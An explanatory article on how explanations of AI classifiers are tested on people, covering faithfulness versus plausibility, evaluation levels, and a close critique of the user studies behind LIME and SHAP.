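# Testing AI explanations on people: ratings, user studies and usefulness for specific tasks

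## What does it mean to test an explanation on people?

Explainable AI is a research field that develops methods for showing people why an AI model gave a particular output. In this field, an explanation is whatever a person is shown for that purpose, such as highlighted words, a similar earlier case, a rule, or a few sentences of written reasons. Testing an explanation on people means recruiting participants, showing them explanations, and recording either what they think of the explanations or what they can do with them. The papers that introduced two popular methods, LIME in 2016 and SHAP in 2017, made such tests familiar.

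### A classifier and its missing reasons

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A trained classifier gets its sorting rule from examples instead of from a programmer. To sort a hotel chain's guest reviews, for example, a developer gathers thousands of reviews that people have already labelled positive or negative. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers in the program until its outputs match most of the labels. Given a new review, the finished classifier returns a label and a probability, such as "negative, 91%". Lenders build credit models on the same principle. *A Literature Review on Bias in Supervised Machine Learning* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Charles and colleagues, 2024), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, describes models that use known inputs, such as credit history, to predict one fixed outcome, such as default on a new loan.

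No step of this produces a reason, but some models are simple enough to read anyway. A linear model, for example, gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, so anyone with the list of weights can see which words affected the verdict. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) calls such models white boxes. It calls a model a black box if it either gives no access to its internal numbers or is too complex for a person to follow, as most neural networks are.

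Secrecy and complexity are different obstacles to understanding a model. Disclosure would help if a lender keeps its credit model secret, but it does little for a large neural network, because a reader who has all of the network's millions of numbers still cannot say why it classified a hotel review as negative. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* and suggest that explanation methods might help with complexity. They also caution that people can fully understand how an algorithm works and still find it unreasonable or unjust.

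### Kinds of explanation

Suppose the review reads, "Great location, but the room was filthy and nobody at reception cared." The hotel's staff see a verdict of "negative" and the review with some of its words marked. "Filthy" is dark red, "nobody" is a paler red, and "great" is green because it counted toward a positive verdict.

The colours represent a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. One way to get the numbers is to delete words one at a time and rerun the classifier. If the probability of "negative" drops from 91% to 60% without "filthy", that word scores 31 points. If it rises to 95% without "great", that word scores minus 4. Two more elaborate methods are LIME, which fits a simple model that imitates the classifier on inputs similar to the one being explained, and SHAP, which averages a word's contribution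 over many combinations of the other words.

Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that scoring each word separately has a limit, because some words matter only together. In "not clean", for example, "not" matters because "clean" follows it. Some methods therefore score pairs of words or phrases.

Feature attributions are the commonest kind of explanation in the 97 papers with user studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed. Other kinds would present the hotel review differently:

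- An example-based explanation puts a few similar reviews from the training data beside it.
- A counterfactual explanation, as Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, defines it, gives the smallest change to the input that would produce a different output. Replace "filthy" with "spotless", say, and the verdict turns positive.
- A concept-based explanation names a broader idea, such as cleanliness, in place of particular words.
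- A rule states a condition: any review with "filthy" in it comes out negative.
- A written rationale is ordinary prose: "The guest found the room dirty and the staff indifferent."

Written reasons have become more common with language models, which can both sort the reviews and write the reasons. In one common arrangement, the model gives its verdict first and then generates a rationale from the review and the verdict, so the rationale cannot have contributed to the verdict. Chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer, comes early enough that it could influence the answer, but Sun warns that even a coherent chain of steps may be a justification after the fact.

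### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be good in two separate ways. Faithfulness, which some papers call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately the explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible it seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often conflated the two or never said which they were measuring.

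An explanation can satisfy someone and still be unfaithful to the model. Suppose a loan model has learned to rely heavily on an applicant's postcode and hardly at all on income. It turns down an applicant, who asks why. Telling her that her postcode lowered her score would be faithful, but she will not like it. If she is told instead that her income is too low for the loan, she may well be satisfied, because income sounds like something a lender should consider, even though the explanation is false.

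There is some evidence for the dislike. Responsible Finance's *UK public think credit scores unfair* (2023), part of a campaign by social-purpose lenders to reform credit scoring, reports that 70% of 2,000 UK adults polled thought it unfair for a person's postcode or location to count against their score. The model is also plausible. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues cite work on redlining by UK landlords, which could leave lasting differences in risk between the areas where minority ethnic groups tend to live and other areas. They also cite US research in which more complex credit models put minority borrowers at a disadvantage, partly by inferring race. The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2023), which represents UK consumers, lists postcode among the data that may stand in for protected characteristics.

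So the unwelcome explanation would let the applicant or a regulator see that something may be wrong, while the plausible one would hide it. US credit rules firmly favor faithfulness. *Comment for 1002.9*, official guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires a lender's stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if she cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. But the lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against her, so the explanation she gets is faithful but not very informative.

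Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue in itself.

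Jacovi and Goldberg argue that participants cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge that would not need the explanation. This seems right about a participant who sees only the verdict and the marked words. "Filthy" looks like an excellent reason for a negative verdict whether or not the classifier used it. The argument does not apply to an experimenter who has built the system around a known rule and can check the participants' beliefs against it.

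### Three levels of evaluation

The standard classification of these tests comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand, and distinguish three levels of evaluation by who takes part and what the participants do.

Application-grounded evaluation has experts do the real task. If the explanations are meant to help doctors make diagnoses, doctors use them to do so and the researcher counts errors. For the hotel chain, the complaints staff would handle real reviews with and without the marked words. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask for a demanding baseline, which is how well human explanations help other people do the same task. They allow a shorter or partial version of the task when experts have little time. This level of evaluation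 directly tests whether the system serves its purpose, but it is slow and expensive.

Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task, often called a proxy task, that keeps the essence of the real one. For example, members of the public might read twenty hotel reviews on a screen and guess each verdict. Lay participants are cheaper and easier to find than experts, and the researcher can control conditions that would vary in a working office, such as time pressure. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a short survey of the field, gives the LIME experiment as a good example of this level. The weak point is deciding which features of the real task the simplified one has to keep, which Doshi-Velez and Kim list as an open problem.

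Functionally-grounded evaluation scores an explanation with a formula and involves no participants. A researcher can delete the marked words and measure how far the classifier's confidence falls, or keep only the marked words and check whether the classification stays the same. A simpler score counts the marked words, on the assumption that shorter explanations are easier to follow. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought computed scores were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model in question. They thought such scores might also be appropriate for immature methods or where human experiments would be unethical.

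Most evaluations are done at this level. Rong and colleagues estimate that about 20% of evaluation projects involve human subjects. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares three computed criteria for faithfulness and shows that no two of them always rank explanations in the same order. A developer's choice of criterion may therefore determine which explanation ranks highest.

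### What a study can ask of participants

Once people are in the room, a researcher can ask four things of them, and the answers are evidence about different matters.

The easiest thing to ask participants for is a rating, which is their opinion of an explanation, given on a scale or as a choice between explanations. Stefanowski describes a survey in which respondents saw up to six explanations of how a neural network had recognised an animal in a photograph. They picked at most two as the best, without knowing which method had produced which. Participants can also rate their own state of mind, for example by marking how far they agree that they understand the algorithm. Ratings therefore measure plausibility, satisfaction or perceived understanding, none of which depends on what the model actually did.

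Researchers can also ask participants for their own explanation and compare it with the one being tested. Participants read the hotel review and mark the words that would justify calling it negative, and the researchers measure the overlap with the words marked in the explanation. The SHAP paper used a comparison with human intuition as part of its evidence. The overlap measures agreement with human reasoning about the review. If the classifier reached the right verdict for a silly reason, a faithful explanation should agree poorly with the human one, and a high score would suggest that the explanation is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided answers at all.

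Prediction tasks differ because the participant can be wrong about the model. In forward simulation, the participant predicts the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input. For example, they might predict whether the verdict would still be negative if the guest had written "dusty". The correct answer is whatever the classifier outputs, even if that output is a mistake, so scoring doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. How well a person can predict the model's outputs is called simulatability, and studies usually compare it with and without explanations.

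Finally, researchers can ask people to do a task with the explanation's help, such as making a diagnosis, deciding whether to accept the model's answer, or finding out what is wrong with the model. They measure the explanation's usefulness by correct decisions, time taken or faults found. They often look for overreliance, which is accepting a model's answer when it is wrong, and for complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

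An explanation can help people without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would accept more of the right answers, reject more of the wrong ones, and do better at their task, even though every highlight would be false as an account of what drove the output. The case is extreme, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any correlation between how convincing the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance.

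A single study can combine several of these requests. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults and showed each of them five invented credit applications, with the algorithm's decision and one of four styles of explanation. Participants accepted or challenged each decision and earned money for correct answers. They then answered three comprehension questions about the algorithm, and finally said how helpful the information was and how confident they felt about challenging a decision. The study therefore measures performance, understanding and opinion in the same people, and the three may not agree.

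### Why people at all

One reason to test explanations on people, even though they cannot see inside the model, is that the usual test is unavailable. A researcher can easily test a classifier's verdicts by counting how many match the labels that come with the reviews. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that explanations have no such reference answer. For instance, nobody has a list of the true reasons behind the verdict on the filthy room.

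Researchers have found partial substitutes. In the HateXplain benchmark, annotators highlighted the parts of a text that justified their own decisions, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that such highlights could serve as reference explanations. However, they show the annotators' reasons, which may differ from the model's, and the survey finds no equivalent for explanations in free prose. Researchers can also build artificial data in which one planted feature determines the right answer, then check whether the explanation points to that feature. Baer and colleagues caution that a model can be highly accurate on such data without relying on the planted feature.

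The other reason would hold even if someone found the reference answers. Explanations are for people to use, and Stefanowski stresses that their usefulness depends on who receives them, what that person already knows and what they are trying to do. A printout of every multiplication the classifier performed on the hotel review would be as faithful as an explanation can get, but the hotel manager couldn't use it. To measure its usefulness, a researcher would have to show it to a manager or someone similar.

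## How did the LIME study test whether explanations help with a task?

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and tested its explanations by having people use them to pick the better of two classifiers, repair a bad one, or work out what a bad one was relying on.

The LIME paper is motivated by a problem with judging a classifier by its accuracy on validation data, as developers usually do. Validation data are labelled examples that developers hold back from training, and if they share a quirk with the training data, the accuracy figure will be too high. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a dataset in which a patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the answer the model had to predict. A classifier could score well by learning ID numbers and then fail on new patients. An explanation that listed "patient ID" would reveal the problem, which developers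 would miss if they looked only at the accuracy figure or the raw records.

### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It is local because it explains one output at a time, and model-agnostic because it works with any classifier a programmer can run. The classifier gave the review of the filthy hotel room a 91% probability of being negative, and LIME explains that prediction in four steps.

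1. The program treats the review as a list of twelve words and makes thousands of copies, each with a random selection of the words deleted. The number of deleted words also varies at random.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "negative". The copy that lacks only "filthy", for example, scores 60%.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original review.
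4. It fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's probabilities from the presence or absence of a few words. Errors on the heavily weighted copies count most. The number that the linear model attaches to each word becomes that word's score in the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the review and f is the classifier, so f(x) is the probability of "negative". G is the family of possible explanations, in this case all linear models over the presence and absence of words, and g is one member of it. L measures how badly g imitates f in the neighbourhood of x, and πₓ defines that neighbourhood. Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. The explanation ξ(x) is the g with the smallest total. Written out, the imitation error is

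L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where the sum runs over all the altered copies, z is a copy, and z′ is the same copy as a list of ones and zeros. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is a measure of distance (cosine distance, for text), and σ sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. Suppose σ is 0.25. A copy that lacks one of the twelve words lies at a distance of about 0.04 from the original and gets a weight of 0.97. A copy that lacks nine of them lies at a distance of 0.5 and gets a weight of 0.02, so it hardly affects the fit.

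The complexity term, Ω(g), only limits the explanation's length. It is zero if the linear model uses K words or fewer and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so the program selects them with Lasso, a regression method that drives most of the scores to zero, and then fits the scores of those words by least squares. With 5,000 altered copies, this took under three seconds on a laptop for a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees.

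For photographs, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and greys out some of them, just as it deletes words from text. In the talk *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, LIME co-creator Singh gives an example in which Google's image classifier put the probability of "Labrador" at 0.21. For three copies with different patches greyed out, the probabilities were 0.92, 0.001 and 0.34. The finished explanation shows the patches with the highest positive scores and greys out everything else, according to O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*.

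Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that short linear explanations have limits. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain why, because the tint is everywhere. If the classifier's behaviour is far from linear even among close copies, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. Phrases such as "not clean" are a small example, because the effect of "not" depends on the word after it, and a linear model can only add up a separate score for each word. The program can at least measure how well the linear model matched the classifier on the altered copies and show the user the result.

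### Choosing which examples to show

A user learns little about the classifier as a whole from a single explanation, and few users will read hundreds. For a user willing to read B explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues' submodular pick looks for up to B documents whose explanations together show as many of the important words as possible.

The program first runs LIME on every document and puts the results in a table W, with a row for each document and a column for each word. The entry W_ij is the size of word j's score in document i, ignoring its sign. The overall importance of a word is I_j = √(Σᵢ W_ij), so words that figure in many explanations count for more. The coverage of a set of documents V is then

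c(V, W, I) = Σⱼ 1[W_ij > 0 for some i in V] · I_j

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a word counts once however often it appears in the set.

Suppose all the scores are 0 or 1, and "filthy" appears in nine explanations, "rude" in four and "noisy" in one. Their importances are 3, 2 and 1. A review explained by "filthy" and "rude" has a coverage of 5, so the program picks it first. A second review explained by the same two words would add nothing to the coverage, while a review explained by "noisy" would add 1, so the program picks that one next.

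Finding the best possible set is too slow for large collections, so the program adds one document at a time, always choosing the one that adds the most coverage. Coverage is submodular, meaning that a document never adds more to a set than it would add to a smaller part of that set. This guarantees that the method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues left selecting images to future work, because patches in different photographs have no shared vocabulary to count.

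### Simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues ran some of their tests on simulated users, which are fixed rules for how a person might react to an explanation. They trained classifiers on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, and compared LIME with three other ways of choosing up to ten words to explain a prediction. One chose words at random. A greedy method kept removing the word that contributed most to the prediction until the prediction changed. The Parzen method fitted a smooth approximation to the whole classifier and chose the words that the approximation was most sensitive to.

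Before simulating users, the researchers checked the explanations' faithfulness on models simple enough to read. They restricted a logistic regression (a kind of linear model) and a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) to at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. On the book reviews, LIME's explanations included 92% of those words for the logistic regression and 97% for the tree. The greedy method found 64% and 37%. It did badly on the tree because removing one word often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged. These are good results for LIME, but people need it for models they cannot read, where this check is impossible.

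Next they simulated a user deciding which verdicts to trust. They marked a random 25% of the words as untrustworthy, as if the user knew that those words were leaked data or stray page headers. A verdict counted as untrustworthy if deleting all the marked words changed it. The simulated user saw only the explanation, subtracted the scores of any marked words it contained, and distrusted the verdict if this changed the linear model's prediction. LIME's F1 score, which penalises both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust, was between 91.8 and 96.7 out of 100, depending on the classifier and dataset. Parzen scored between 81.7 and 94.3, the greedy method between 45.0 and 58.1, and random words between 14 and 15.

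The greedy and random scores look worse than they should. Those methods don't give words weights that can be subtracted, so Ribeiro and colleagues had the simulated user distrust any prediction whose explanation contained a marked word. With a quarter of the vocabulary marked, ten random words have only about a 6% chance of including none, so this user rejected nearly every prediction. Parzen is the fairer comparison because its user followed the same rule as LIME's. LIME's lead over Parzen ranged from about 2 to 13 points.

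The remaining simulation was a choice between two random forests, which are classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, so it seemed useful for predicting the class. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both classes and was useless. They trained pairs of forests until they found two that differed by at most 0.1 percentage points in validation accuracy and at least 5 points in test accuracy. The simulated user read some explanations from each forest, marked every artificial feature in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on marked features.

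Over 800 runs, the user picked the right forest more often with LIME than with the greedy method. The submodular pick helped most when the user saw only a few examples. Parzen did only slightly better than chance.

These tests are functionally-grounded in Doshi-Velez and Kim's classification, since no people took part. A simulated user recognises every bad word and never loses concentration or makes an arithmetic mistake. The results are therefore good evidence that LIME's explanations contain useful information, but a real person might miss it.

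### Picking the better classifier

For the tests with real people, Ribeiro and colleagues used posts about Christianity and atheism from 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of old internet discussion posts. Their classifier told the two apart with 94.0% accuracy on test posts, partly by using clues that had nothing to do with either topic. The word "Posting", which comes from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The names of prolific posters were clues too. Ribeiro told the podcast Data Skeptic that such patterns are easy to miss even in a model whose weights anyone can read, because the vocabulary is very big and the model also learns sensible clues, such as the word "Christianity".

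To test the classifier on other text, the researchers downloaded 819 web pages about each of the two subjects. Its accuracy on these pages was 57.3%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. They then removed many of the junk features from the training posts and trained a second classifier, which scored 88.6% on the test posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Choosing between the two by test accuracy would therefore favor the first classifier, even though it did worse on the web pages.

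The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They had basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. Each saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with up to six words per explanation, and said which classifier they thought would do better in the real world and why. Ribeiro and colleagues produced the explanations with either LIME or the greedy method and chose the posts either by submodular pick or at random. They tested each of the four combinations with 100 people.

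With LIME and the submodular pick, 89% of workers chose the better classifier, compared with 68% with greedy explanations of randomly chosen posts. The other two combinations scored 75% and 80%. LIME beat the greedy method under both ways of selecting posts, and the submodular pick beat random selection with both kinds of explanation. With 100 people in a condition, each percentage could easily be off by several points, so the gap between 68% and 89% is much less likely to be due to chance than the gap between 75% and 80%. Most workers said they chose the classifier that used more meaningful words, although a few got confused and chose for arbitrary reasons.

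No group did the task without explanations. In his talk, Singh charts the 89% against a bar labelled "Guessing". That is a reasonable baseline for showing that the highlighting carried some information about the classifiers. Both classifiers read the same posts, so if the highlighting had carried no such information, the workers would have been guessing, and 89% is far too high for that. But the comparison doesn't show how much the explanations added to what workers could have done with only the posts and the two sets of verdicts. They probably could have done very little, because the verdicts on six posts would often have been identical, and where they differed, the worse classifier would more often have been right. This is a guess, though, and the researchers could have tested it by recruiting a group that saw no explanations.

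The result also may not extend to other classifiers. The workers preferred the classifier that used sensible words, and it was the better one because the researchers had made it by removing senseless words. The same preference would mislead people if the better model relied on a clue that looked odd but was sound, or if the worse one relied on words that looked sensible but were useless outside the training data. The fault in the study does occur in practice, however. Ribeiro and colleagues note that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this dataset that would not work on other text.

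### Deleting words

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked Mechanical Turk workers to improve the worse classifier. Each worker saw ten posts with ten highlighted words in each, and marked the words that the classifier should stop using. The researchers then retrained the classifier without the marked words.

Ten workers started the process, producing ten classifiers. Five workers then cleaned each of those, producing 50, and five more cleaned each of the 50, producing 250. A round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so the three rounds behind each final classifier took just under 11 minutes. With the submodular pick, average accuracy on the web pages rose from 57% to about 74%. In his talk, Singh compares the workers' results with those of a classifier that the researchers had cleaned themselves without explanations, presumably the one that scored 69.0%.

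Each line of three workers deleted an average of 200 words with the submodular pick and 157 with random posts, and the submodular pick also produced more accurate classifiers. Each line saw at most 300 highlighted words over three rounds, so with the submodular pick the workers deleted about two-thirds or more of them. They largely agreed on which words to delete, and 174 of the 200 were each chosen by at least half of the workers. When the first worker in a line did badly, later workers tended to make up for it.

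This is a demanding way to score an explanation, because the score depends on how well the retrained classifier performs and not on the workers' opinions. The workers did not know that the web pages existed. If the explanations had highlighted words that the classifier didn't use, deleting those words would have changed very little.

This experiment also lacks a group that did the same job without explanations. Workers with a plain list of the most common words in the posts might also have struck out "Posting" and "Host". Both groups had LIME, so the comparison with random posts measures the value of choosing examples well. For evidence on raw data, Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study by Groce and colleagues, in which participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup posts and did not notice the serious problems. That result is suggestive, but it comes from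 different people working with a different system.

The paper also gives few details about how the study was run. If every classifier came from a different worker, 310 people took part in each version, but Mueller and colleagues say only "at least 15" in their review. They recommend that explainable AI researchers describe their participants, procedures and control conditions as fully as experimental psychologists do.

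### Huskies and wolves

For the remaining experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose its 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

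The 27 participants needed to know what a spurious correlation was. Mueller and colleagues describe them as graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, though one version of the paper also mentions professors. The participants first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The participants said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each person had mentioned snow or the background as a possible factor.

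| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The fall in trust is hard to interpret. Participants saw only a bad classifier, so lower trust was always the right response. Trust would have fallen if the explanations helped people judge the classifier, but it would also have fallen if grey pictures with a few visible patches make people suspicious of any classifier. Showing some participants a classifier that really did look at the animals would have separated the two possibilities. Trust in that classifier would have held steady or risen if the explanations improved people's judgement, and fallen if they made people suspicious in general.

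Ribeiro and colleagues expect explanations to raise trust when a model behaves reasonably. They give the example of a photograph of an acoustic guitar that Google's classifier labelled as electric. LIME highlighted the fretboard, and they argue that this should increase a user's trust because the mistake is understandable. They did not test this example on participants.

Asking the same people twice was also a problem, because repeating a question after showing new material strongly hints that the answer should change. Some participants might also have noticed the snow on a second look without the explanations, as 12 of them had on the first. A control group that saw the photographs twice without explanations would have shown how many.

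These objections apply less to the snow answers than to the trust answers. Someone who was generally suspicious might write that the algorithm seemed unreliable, but suspicion alone would not lead them to mention snow. There was also a right answer, because the researchers had built the classifier to depend on snow and had checked that it did. The number of people who found that answer rose from fewer than half to nearly all after they saw the explanations, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that they were also much more certain of it. The answer was easy to see in the explanations, since the visible patches were mostly snow, but users would want explanations that are easy to read correctly.

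Mueller and colleagues list task performance as "not evaluated" for this study, which seems too harsh. The study measured whether crowd workers chose the classifier that did better on the web pages, and whether deleting the words they selected raised the classifier's accuracy. In both tasks, a participant could have found the explanations entirely convincing and still got the answer wrong. The researchers could mark the answers because they already knew what was wrong with the classifiers. A developer who uses LIME usually doesn't, and later studies of fault-finding examined that harder case.

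## What does it show when an explanation agrees with human intuition?

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and compared its explanations with people's own. Participants learned a very simple scoring rule, saw one result, and divided the credit for it among the inputs. SHAP's division matched the most common human answer. This supports SHAP's rule for dividing credit, but it is weak evidence that SHAP helps anyone understand a complicated model.

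### Dividing credit

SHAP uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) introduces the idea with employees who share a company's profit. Suppose Ana would earn £60 alone, Ben would earn £20 alone, and together they earn £100. If Ana starts and Ben joins her, she adds £60 and he adds £40. If Ben starts, he adds £20 and she adds £80. Their Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, £70 for Ana and £30 for Ben.

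With more people, the calculation averages over every order in which they could join:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of people, the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include person i, and v(S) is what that group earns. The first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The second is what person i adds to the group.

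To explain a model, SHAP treats the inputs as the people and the output as the earnings. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so SHAP defines v(S) as the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. If the hotel chain's classifier gives the average review a 40% probability of being negative, SHAP divides the rise from 40% to 91% among the words in the review of the filthy room.

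The number of groups doubles with every extra input, so programs usually estimate the values. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP does this with LIME's procedure but different weights. LIME gives the most weight to copies that resemble the original review, while Kernel SHAP gives the most to copies that keep nearly all of the words or nearly none. Lundberg and Lee proved that the linear fit produces Shapley values when it uses their weights and the length of the explanation isn't limited.

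They argue for these values on the basis of three properties:

- Local accuracy: the scores and the starting value add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: an input that is absent from the case gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input contributes more, or the same, whatever other inputs are present, its score does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee built on earlier results in game theory to prove that, among explanations that add up one score per input, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's usual weights violate local accuracy, consistency or both. But a proof cannot show that an explanation should have these properties, and Lundberg and Lee turned to people for evidence that the properties matter.

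### Sickness scores and prize money

The study's premise was that a good explanation of a model should agree with the explanations given by people who understand the model. The participants were Mechanical Turk workers, and the models were simple enough to describe in a sentence or two.

In one test, a patient's sickness score was 0 with no symptoms, 5 with either a fever or a cough, and 2 with both. Thirty people explained a score of 2. Whichever symptom comes first adds 5, and the other then subtracts 3. Averaging over both orders gives each symptom ½(5) + ½(2 − 5) = 1.

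In the other test, three men together won a dollar for each question the best of them answered correctly. They got 5, 4 and 0 right, so they won $5, and 52 people decided how to divide it among them. The first man adds $5 if he comes before the second man and $1 if he comes after, so his Shapley value is the average, $3. The second man adds $4 if he comes before the first and nothing if he comes after, so his value is $2. The third man always adds nothing, so his value is $0.

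The prize test mattered because of DeepLIFT, a rival method that traces a neural network's output back through its layers and compares each part's activity with a reference level. Many image networks contain steps that keep only the largest of several numbers. For such steps, *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives a rule that assigns all the credit to the largest input. With reference scores of zero, the first man would get the whole $5. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which describes a newer version of DeepLIFT, lists how to handle these steps as an open question. Lundberg and Lee presented SHAP's result as an answer to it.

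Lundberg and Lee show LIME's scores only as bars in a chart, but a short calculation shows why they can differ from SHAP's. If LIME weighted all four combinations of symptoms equally, it would also give each symptom a score of 1, but its linear model would predict a sickness score of 4 for the patient instead of 2. If it gave almost no weight to the combination least like the patient, the one with no symptoms, each symptom's score would approach −3. This negative score accurately describes the rule, because curing either symptom alone would raise the patient's sickness score by 3, even though it sounds absurd for a symptom.

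Lundberg and Lee report only people's most common answer in each test, so readers cannot tell whether SHAP agreed with nearly everyone or with a minority. If thirty people gave a dozen different divisions, for example, the most common one could have come from only six of them.

The choice of tests is another weakness. In a published review of *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), a NIPS reviewer wrote that the cases had been picked to suit SHAP and described one that might not suit it. In that case, part of an image network outputs zero unless the image matches a pattern well enough. When it outputs zero, a person might say that no pixel mattered, but SHAP may give some pixels positive values and others negative ones. For example, suppose a detector adds the scores of two patches, subtracts 1, and outputs zero if the result is negative. If the patches score 3 and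 −3, the output is zero, the same as for a blank image, but their Shapley values are 1 and −1. The reviewer later wrote that Lundberg and Lee had addressed the concerns and corrected the issues, but the published paper still has only the two original tests.

### Later tests on people

In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed 34 people a decision tree for disease risk. The risk was 80 for a patient with both a fever and a cough and about 0 for anyone else, which made the average 20. Participants divided the 60-point rise from 20 to 80 between the two symptoms.

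SHAP gives each symptom 30 points. The competing Saabas method follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each symptom with the change in expected risk at its branch. The tree branches on fever first, which raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, and then on cough, which raises it to 80. So fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40, only because of the order of the branches. Worse, when the researchers added 10 points of risk for a cough and the new tree branched on cough first, the Saabas score for cough fell from 40 to 25. The SHAP score rose from 30 to 35, as consistency requires.

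This time the researchers published the spread of answers. An equal split was the most common answer. Fewer people gave more credit to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough. The Saabas division therefore had some support, though less than the alternatives.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, extended the test to four rules and 33 people. Under every rule, fever and cough each added 2 to a sickness score, and headache never affected it. The AND rule added 6 more if both fever and cough were present, the OR rule if at least one was, and the XOR rule if exactly one was. The SUM rule added nothing more. For each rule, participants divided the score among the symptoms for a patient with only a headache, one with a headache and a cough, and one with all three symptoms. The researchers took the most popular division in each of the twelve cases as the human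 consensus. Methods based on Shapley values agreed with it almost perfectly in all twelve, while the Saabas method differed in several.

The twelve cases are very alike, so they add less evidence to the original two tests than twelve varied cases would. In each one, a participant could get the Shapley answer by dividing the score equally among the present symptoms that the rule used. The same shortcut gives 1 and 1 for the original sickness score and 30 and 30 for the disease risk. Only the prize test has contributors who deserve different amounts, and a simple rule nearly works there too. Dividing the $5 in proportion to scores of 5, 4 and 0 gives $2.78, $2.22 and nothing, which rounds to the Shapley answer of $3, $2 and nothing.

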